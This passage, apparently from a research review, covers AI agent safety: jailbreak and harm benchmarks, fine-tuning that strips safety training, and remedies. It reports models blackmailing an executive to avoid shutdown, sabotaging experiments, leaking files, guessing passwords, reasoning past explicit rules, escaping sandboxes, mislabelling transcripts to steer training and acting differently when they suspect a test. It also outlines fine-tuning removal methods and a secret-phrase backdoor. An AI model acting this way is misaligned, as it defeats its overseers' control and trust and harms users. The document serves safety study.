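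To test whether the long web pages that browser agents read had weakened their refusals, the team put about 25,000 tokens of web page text before the chat requests. GPT-4o's rate of attempting them did not rise. The figures count attempts rather than completed harm, and GPT-4o judged which responses were attempts, with some errors in both directions.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) also scored how well the agent did the harmful task. It used 110 basic tasks, expanded into 440 variants, covering 11 areas such as fraud and harassment. Each task required the agent to use several simulated tools, usually in a particular order. The harm score gives partial credit for each step, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low. For the jailbreak, the researchers slightly adapted a single template written for chatbots and tried it once per task.

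| Model (2024) | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

The agents remained competent when jailbroken. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, almost the same as on harmless versions of the tasks. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests helped some models much more than others. It cut GPT-4o's harm score on requests without a jailbreak from 48.4% to 16.6%, but Mistral Large 2's only from 82.2% to 69.1%.

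*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and also concluded that safety training does not fully transfer to agents. The likely reason is that safety training barely covered requests to agents. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. Wei and colleagues (2023) had described this kind of failure as mismatched generalisation.

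#### Results from 2026

Newer models refuse more consistently, but not every time. Anthropic tested its models as coding agents on 61 requests that break its rules, such as requests for malware, and on 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times. Another test asked models to do 112 harmful tasks on a computer, such as collecting data on people without authorisation. The results are for the tuned models without additional safeguards.

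| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Opus 5 did not refuse about 67 of the 610 malicious coding runs. The average does not show whether these came from the same six or seven requests every time or were spread over all 61 requests. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the malicious requests but also refused or failed many more of the permitted ones, which makes it a worse choice for a company whose security staff use the model.

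Anthropic asked a version of Opus 5 with reduced harmlessness training to run political influence campaigns on simulated social networks, and it scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in the two scenarios. The fully trained model refused to take part. It presumably had much the same ability, so its refusal must come from the harmlessness training.

#### Harm that the request does not mention

All of these tests use plainly malicious requests. A dishonest user of an office agent can instead ask for a series of ordinary-looking tasks. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* with a founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 without the investors' knowledge. He asks the agent to send the investors a final figure, answer a query from one of them and tidy up a spreadsheet. The files the agent reads for these tasks contain evidence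 of the fraud.

The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the agent created or altered a company record in a way that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In the GPT-5.5 run that the researchers describe in most detail, the agent replaced the line recording the payment with a vague one. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment.

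These rates do not rank the models reliably, because the researchers developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models and keeping the ones that produced harmful behavior. They did much of this on Claude Opus 4.5, which should have raised its rate, yet it altered records in only two runs, so the differences between developers seem partly real. To refuse harmful requests, an agent also has to notice when several requests that look harmless add up to a harmful one. A high refusal rate on openly malicious tasks is weak evidence that it does.

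### Overreach during legitimate work

An agent that refuses every malicious request can still break rules while doing legitimate tasks. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. After an accidental logout, an early version guessed passwords and eventually found another way into the service that somebody had left open.

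Explicit rules do not always prevent harmful actions. In one case, a near-final version of Opus 5 was instructed not to use the command line to fetch web pages that its approved tool could not reach, and to inform the user instead. In its reasoning, the model cited this rule, argued that a strict reading would be absurd, and concluded that the rule did not apply. It then fetched the page without telling the user. In Anthropic's broader automated tests, Opus 5 was less reckless than earlier models overall but ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5.

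Training that rewards finished tasks may encourage harmful actions. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's reinforcement learning, it found episodes in which the model worked around a restriction to reach tools, credentials or information it was not meant to have. More often, the model did work that nobody had requested. When one user asked only how a piece of software worked, the model found a bug, considered asking permission to fix it, and then fixed it without asking, though it disclosed what it had done.

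#### Tests in a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it. To measure overreach, Anthropic weakened a sandbox and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reported the improvement. Fable, the model Anthropic offers to all users, is Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards.

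This test is the closest to the password example, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement. But at 3.1%, an agent still uses about one opening in 32. If the attempts were independent and equally likely, an agent that came across 100 such openings would have about a 96% chance of using at least one. The rate is far higher than the 0.01% from monitoring mainly because Anthropic built an opening into the test, whereas most ordinary completions offer nothing to exploit. An organisation with passwords scattered across its shared drives would face a risk between these two rates, depending on how often its agents come across the passwords.

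#### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents being tested entered the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and then accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

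Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. These cases fall between harm on request and overreach, because Claude was asked to break into systems and broke into real ones that its instructions had described as simulated.

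Mythos 5 gave a clearer example of overreach in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

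Neither set of incidents gives a rate for ordinary agents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found its four cases again but no others as serious, though the model probably had no internet access in most of them. The institute's rate of nine in 43 comes from a model that was trying to hack something with its cybersecurity safeguards off. The incidents do show that a mistaken belief about where the boundary lies can be enough for an agent to cross it, and that the testers' good intentions did not prevent this.

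Organisations may not notice harmful actions by these models. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reported that agents under evaluation had read confidential files at several Indian companies and that none of the companies detected it. The report is short and names no companies, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### Acting against the user or operator

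The best-known evidence that models may act for their own ends is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model with an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their assigned goal. Explicit instructions not to do such things made both blackmail and leaking much less common but did not eliminate them.

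Even here, it is hard to tell whether a model is overreaching on its task or pursuing its own ends. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model justifies blackmail by arguing that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing the goal it had been given. If that was its reason, it was taking its assigned task much too far.

Many people objected that the scenarios were contrived, because the emails placed a threat and a means of blackmail side by side and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behavior typical of AIs in the science fiction it was trained on. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other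 than Claude.

But such an explanation does not remove the risk, because real situations can also resemble stories. Lynch and colleagues mention a case from outside the laboratory in which a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

#### Sabotage, leaks and false labels in 2026

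Lynch and colleagues' follow-up used subtler scenarios. In two of them, the agent works at an AI company. In the first, it has objected to an experiment it is working on, and its manager has told it that the decision is final. In the second, it finds that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and managers tell it to drop the matter. The table shows the number of runs, out of 20, in which selected models misbehaved, with the fraud scenario for comparison.

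| Model | Altered records in the fraud scenario | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with it without permission | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

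Good behaviour in one column does not predict good behaviour in the next. Sonnet 4.6 never altered records for the dishonest founder, but it interfered with the experiment in more than half of its runs. Both results could come from a readiness to act on moral judgements. In some runs of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 used private information from the founder's laptop to warn his investors. An agent that leaks its user's files whenever it suspects wrongdoing will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can undo the leak.

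The models tested leaked confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. Each model had only 20 runs, so a model with no leaks in those runs could still have a true leak rate of up to 14%. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produce failures, so 3.5% is not an estimate of the leak rate in ordinary work.

A permission can stop one action without changing what the agent is trying to achieve. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues discuss at greatest length, from an earlier version of the leak scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email the company's evidence to outside auditors. The software blocked the message, as it was set up to do. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, kept her informed of developments and helped her word a question, which she posted in a channel that included researchers at other companies.

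A more controlled experiment tested models that grade other models. The grader read a transcript in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label it as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always "non-compliant", and only the stated use of the label changed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that non-compliant transcripts would be used as examples of what future models should not do, compared with 3.3% when told that compliant transcripts would be used that way.

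Because the transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, the difference must come from the stated consequence rather than from contrived emails. Clearer instructions helped. With a stricter definition of compliance, the error rate for Claude graders fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%, and several of them often declined to give a label. Models from other developers made far fewer such errors, but the transcripts concerned surveillance and AI welfare, which the researchers chose because Claude models tend to treat them as morally important.

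### Training that explains the reasons

Better training can greatly reduce this kind of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often the resulting models took a harmful option in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. None of the models had external safeguards.

| Added training data | Amount | Average rate of harmful action |
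|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model does not take the harmful option | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

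Examples of the right action helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. Advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model has no tools and takes no action, matched the best result from the similar scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Anthropic had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%.

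The team also tried selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic was then using as a reward model, but this worked even worse than the plain examples. They believe the preference model was poor at recognizing good conduct in such situations. If so, more reinforcement learning with the same model's scores would not have solved the problem.

Two other methods helped. Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The second method added descriptions of tools to ordinary harmful chat requests, although the model never needed the tools. This made safety training carry over somewhat better to agents, which supports the explanation that earlier training had failed because it contained only chats.

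OpenAI researchers found similar effects with reinforcement learning (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary training. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, but without these conversations. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas including deception, harmful actions by agents and exploiting loopholes in tasks.

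Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour on tests unrelated to health, and training without any health or science material still improved answers about health. The new model was harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but no harder to steer towards helpful answers.

The gains were widespread, covering 44 of the 53 benchmarks, but that count doesn't show how large they were. Many of the benchmarks measure related things, so they are not 53 independent pieces of evidence. Most also test what a model writes, so they don't show whether a more honest and careful model will also leave alone a password it happens to find.

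### How far the improvement carries over

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on something close to a test can hide a problem without solving it. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from the broader material.

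Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less hopeful about the company's methods in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding that some training generalises well. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two older models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and measured success on a limited set of scenarios, as they acknowledge.

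Anthropic had applied the new methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 presumably benefited from them, but it still used outside credentials or files in 39% of the weakened-sandbox scenarios. Learning why blackmail is wrong evidently did not teach it to leave such credentials and files alone when it had a task to finish. One plausible reason is that blackmail is obviously a moral matter, whereas using a password it finds can look like a technical detail. Anthropic lowered the rate in later models, so training can probably address this kind of overreach too, but it seems to require training aimed at it specifically.

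### Models that suspect a test

Rates measured in simulations apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was a test. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

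Mythos 5.2 is especially hard to assess for this reason. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about which way those choices changed, or by how much. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases.

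A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $q$ its rate of harmful action in those runs and $r$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

$$m = a\,q + (1-a)\,r$$

An operator wants to know $r$. If suspicion makes no difference, $q$ equals $r$ and the test is accurate. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so $q = 0$ and $r = m/(1-a)$. For the sandbox result of 3.1%, the worst-case $r$ would be 5.4% if the model suspected a test in 43% of runs, and about 78% if it did so in 96%. Both shares come from other tests, and considering the possibility of a test is very different from acting on it. The 78% is therefore an extreme bound and not a likely value, though the 3.1% result alone doesn't rule it out.

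Suspecting a test can also make a model less careful. In the hacking exercises that reached real organisations, Claude's instructions described the targets as simulated, which may well have had this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that secretly sabotaged the experiment most often, also voiced suspicion of a test most often, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

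Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem, because the actions have real consequences whether or not the model suspects a test. However, monitors can miss harmful actions, and models can suspect a test even during real use. In the case of the forbidden web page, Anthropic's examination of Opus 5's internal states suggested that the model was considering how a grader might view its actions, although the session was not part of its training.

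## Later fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Developers publish safety results for the models they release, but many organisations then train those models further on their own examples, such as past replies to customers. The published results describe the model before this extra training. The training is usually ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which rewards the model only for imitating the examples. If the examples contain no harmful requests, the training neither rewards refusing such requests nor penalises drift from the safety-trained model, so the model keeps refusing them only if the updates happen not to change that behaviour.

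Some people fine-tune models on purpose to remove refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects even while it still refuses harmful requests.

### Deliberate removal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can remove safety training with little effort. They fine-tuned two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible score. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama's rate rose from 0.3%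 to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety training of all 15 open models they tried, which had 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used only one prompt, a fairly mild one about fake news, and no example answer. They trained the models with a kind of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to improve a model's behaviour, but reversed what it rewarded. On Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 13% of requests before this training and 93% after. The models typically stayed within a few percent of their original usefulness. The models were tested without outer safeguards.

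The 93% depends partly on the test, since the same model went from 0% to 46% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. "One prompt" also makes the training sound more innocent than it was, because the model wrote many answers to that prompt and a second model rewarded the harmful ones. An organisation would not train a model this way by accident. But the experiment shows that refusals on very different subjects rely partly on the same mechanism, since training on one subject weakened refusals on nearly all the others.

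For most companies, the practical danger is downloading an open model that someone else has modified, because the original developer's safety results do not apply to the modified version. A Microsoft team concludes that safety training meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments, and advises teams to test safety as well as capability whenever they adapt a model.

### Accidental loss from harmless data

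Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. With Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly did slightly less damage. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories.

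In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in two open models from 2024. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. The table gives the attack success rate on harmful requests and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

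| Training on Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

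The headline figure of 75.4% comes from a model that had also lost almost 14 points on MMLU. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama scored barely above chance, and no company would deploy it. The LoRA result for Llama after 5,000 examples is more worrying, because that model still scores well on an ability test but answers nearly half of the harmful requests. Qwen barely changed after the same LoRA fine-tuning.

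Extra safety training beforehand did not protect the models. Two versions of Llama that started at 0% rose to 59.6% and 85.7% after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

The type of data probably matters too. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 harmless examples of sorting news stories by topic. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, rose only from 7.0% to 8.0%. Alpaca and Dolly may weaken refusals more because they teach a model to do whatever the user asks, which is closer to complying with a harmful request than sorting news is, but the difference could also come from the training settings. Either way, an organisation can't assume its model will keep refusing harmful requests just because its training data is harmless.

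### Why refusals disappear

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can still detect harmful requests, but the link between detection and refusal is broken. They call this link safety routing and locate it in the model's last layers.

To find it, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each block of weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing request $i$, they computed

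$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

and took its largest eigenvalue, which gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. After 100 harmless examples, this value rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer. In a comparison using correct answers to science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold. However, these gradients tend to grow when the model considers the target answer less likely, so a model that has stopped refusing would score higher whatever the cause. The rise may be a symptom.

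The team also copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. This was almost inevitable because that state determines the next token nearly directly. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers override a signal that reaches them.

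The best evidence is how quickly refusals return. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The repaired Llama models mostly kept their scores on ability tests, apart from a 10.6-point drop on one reading test, so they probably didn't reach 0% by refusing everything. Starting each reply with an apology also cut one model's attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. This is weaker evidence, because even models without safety training tend to complete a refusal once it has begun.

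### Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad data

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe damage that refusal tests can miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The team first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

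Training on secure code did not cause the broad misbehaviour, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The team hypothesises that the model learns the intent the examples seem to express, as well as the code. Models fine-tuned to comply with openly harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour, while the misaligned models usually still refused such requests. A company that repeated only its refusal tests could therefore approve a model that volunteers dangerous advice.

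Later work has found the effect to be real but much less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models on 240 neutral prompts, comparing versions trained on insecure and secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, while three others did so in only one. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

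Researchers disagree about whether stopping fine-tuning early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues thought it would not, because in the model they followed, coding skill was still improving as misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected runs, they could stop before any significant misalignment and keep at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. But under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one, so stopping early seems to have hidden that model's misalignment without preventing it.

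Other results suggest caution about apparent cures. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were equalised, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three remedies used in production, which reduced the misbehaviour, but certain contexts, including harmless ones, still triggered some of it.

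#### Models that also read images

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that a text-only test can miss damage in a model that reads images. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small open model, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. Another model then rated the harmfulness of Gemma's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

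At the study's usual LoRA setting, the average was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text alone. With far fewer trainable weights, it was 39.1 with images and 1.2 on text, so a text-only test would have shown almost nothing wrong. The two tests used different questions, which may account for part of the gap. The training examples also contained images, and Betley and colleagues had found that models misbehave more when a question's format resembles that of the training data.

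When only 10% of the training data was harmful, the score on questions with images still rose from 1.4 to 39.1. The paper reports an identical score and margin of error for the experiment with fewer trainable weights, so one of them may be a copying error. By contrast, Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. No single share of bad data seems to be safe across models and tasks.

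To explain the harmful behaviour, Gulati and Raval propose that it occupies a small part of the model's internal space. Their evidence is that ten directions captured 60–70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's internal states. They calculated this only from misaligned answers, and ordinary answers might be just as concentrated. Retraining on harmless examples and steering the internal states away from the harmful directions each reduced the misbehaviour substantially without eliminating it.

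### Remedies and their costs

The table compares attack success after fine-tuning with and without three kinds of remedy. The tests and models differ, so it does not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Training data | Without remedy | With remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the riskiest 20% of examples | Alpaca and Dolly, average of four open models | 48.0% | 15.1% | 0.4 points of general usefulness |
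| Constrain refusal tokens | Maths, 10% harmful | 94.5% | 29.5% | 0.8 points of accuracy |
| Constrain refusal tokens | News topics, 10% harmful | 95.0% | 13.5% | 0.8 points of accuracy |
| Constrain refusal tokens | Film-review sentiment, 10% harmful | 95.0% | 20.5% | 3.1 points of accuracy |
| Mix in 100 safety examples | 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.8% | 23.0% | not measured |
| Mix in 500 safety examples | Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.8% | 19.7% | not measured |

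#### Screening the training data

The first row comes from Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*. They recorded the internal states of three open models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and extracted the main directions of each kind, $U_{\text{safe}}$ and $U_{\text{unsafe}}$. A training example with internal state $h$ then gets the risk score

$$\frac{\|U_{\text{unsafe}}^{\top}h\|^2-\|U_{\text{safe}}^{\top}h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

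averaged over the three models. A high score means that the example looks more like an unsafe answer than a safe one. Removing 20% of the data at random only reduced attack success to about 42%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right examples. Screening about 14,000 examples took 64 minutes. It does not require the model that the organisation plans to train, so a company could screen its data before uploading it to a hosted service.

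Screening fine-tuning data may work well only with lighter training methods such as LoRA, which Wu and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, and attack success on Llama still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Some harmful signals may also be undetectable by any filter that reads the text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

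#### Constraining the tokens that carry refusals

Wang and colleagues identified 50 tokens, including "cannot" and "I", that were much more probable under the safety-trained model than under its base model in responses to harmful requests. During fine-tuning, they penalised shifts in these tokens' probabilities away from those of a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. This partly restores the drift penalty used in reinforcement learning from preferences, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

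Restricting the penalty to a small set of tokens helped less than the paper's title suggests. On news topics, attack success was 73.0% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and 69.0% with a penalty on only the 50 tokens. Weighting the most important tokens more heavily reduced it to 51.5%. Partly basing the frozen copy's predictions on the reply without the harmful request produced the largest improvement, to 10.5%. A final adjustment improved accuracy slightly but raised attack success to 13.5%.

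The study measured task accuracy and attack success, but not whether the models began refusing harmless requests. Making "cannot" more likely could plausibly cause such refusals.

#### Adding safety examples

When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo never regained its original level of safety. In the Alpaca experiment, increasing the number of safety examples from 500 to 1,000 did not help further. Guo and colleagues got back to 0% with far fewer safety examples, but they added them after the other training had finished. The order may matter because no later training weakened the refusals again, though the teams also used different models.

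### Open models and hosted services

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its safety training, and the developer cannot see the data they use or stop them. Access to the weights also gives a careful organisation more control over its own fine-tuning. It can use LoRA, constrain refusal tokens, and save checkpoints so that it can go back to an earlier one if the safety training weakens.

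On a hosted service, the provider runs the training, so it can reject harmful data, add safety examples and test the model before the customer uses it. It can also keep running its classifiers alongside the adapted model. The customer usually has fewer choices, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that cutting the learning rate to 3% of its normal value on OpenAI's service removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

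A provider's checks on fine-tuning data can fail. In 2023, OpenAI's screening accepted all 100 of the plainly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4 flagged all of them as harmful, so better screening was possible at the time. But GPT-4 did not flag a different set of ten examples, which contained nothing harmful and encouraged general obedience. Training on those ten raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%.

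Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The same team trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but to 63.3% when the request included a secret phrase. A customer who trains on data from an outside supplier could unknowingly produce such a model. OpenAI learned of these results before publication and may have improved its checks since.

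### Tests to repeat after adapting a model

An organisation should run the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning, using the system prompt planned for deployment. Qi and colleagues kept the prompt fixed because the prompt alone affects the results.

| Test | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored by category | An average can hide a large loss in one category |
| Ordinary open questions, some in the format of the training data | Models with emergent misalignment can still pass refusal tests |
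| Every type of input the model will accept | Text-only tests can miss damage that appears with images |
| Sensitive but permitted requests | Some remedies may cause too many refusals |
| Requests for memorised personal data | Further training can increase recall even when its own data is harmless |
| Confidential files and planted instructions, with the real tools connected | Refusal tests do not measure oversharing or resistance to prompt injection |

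The last test matters most for a model connected to company data, but the fine-tuning experiments described here offer little guidance on it because they mainly measured answers to harmful requests and general questions. An organisation that fine-tunes an email assistant cannot assume that the fine-tuned version resists planted instructions as well as the developer's version did.

The tests also need repeating after every training run, even if the data has not changed. Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs and not in the other, although the only deliberate difference was the random seed.

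## What follows for giving a model access to organisational data

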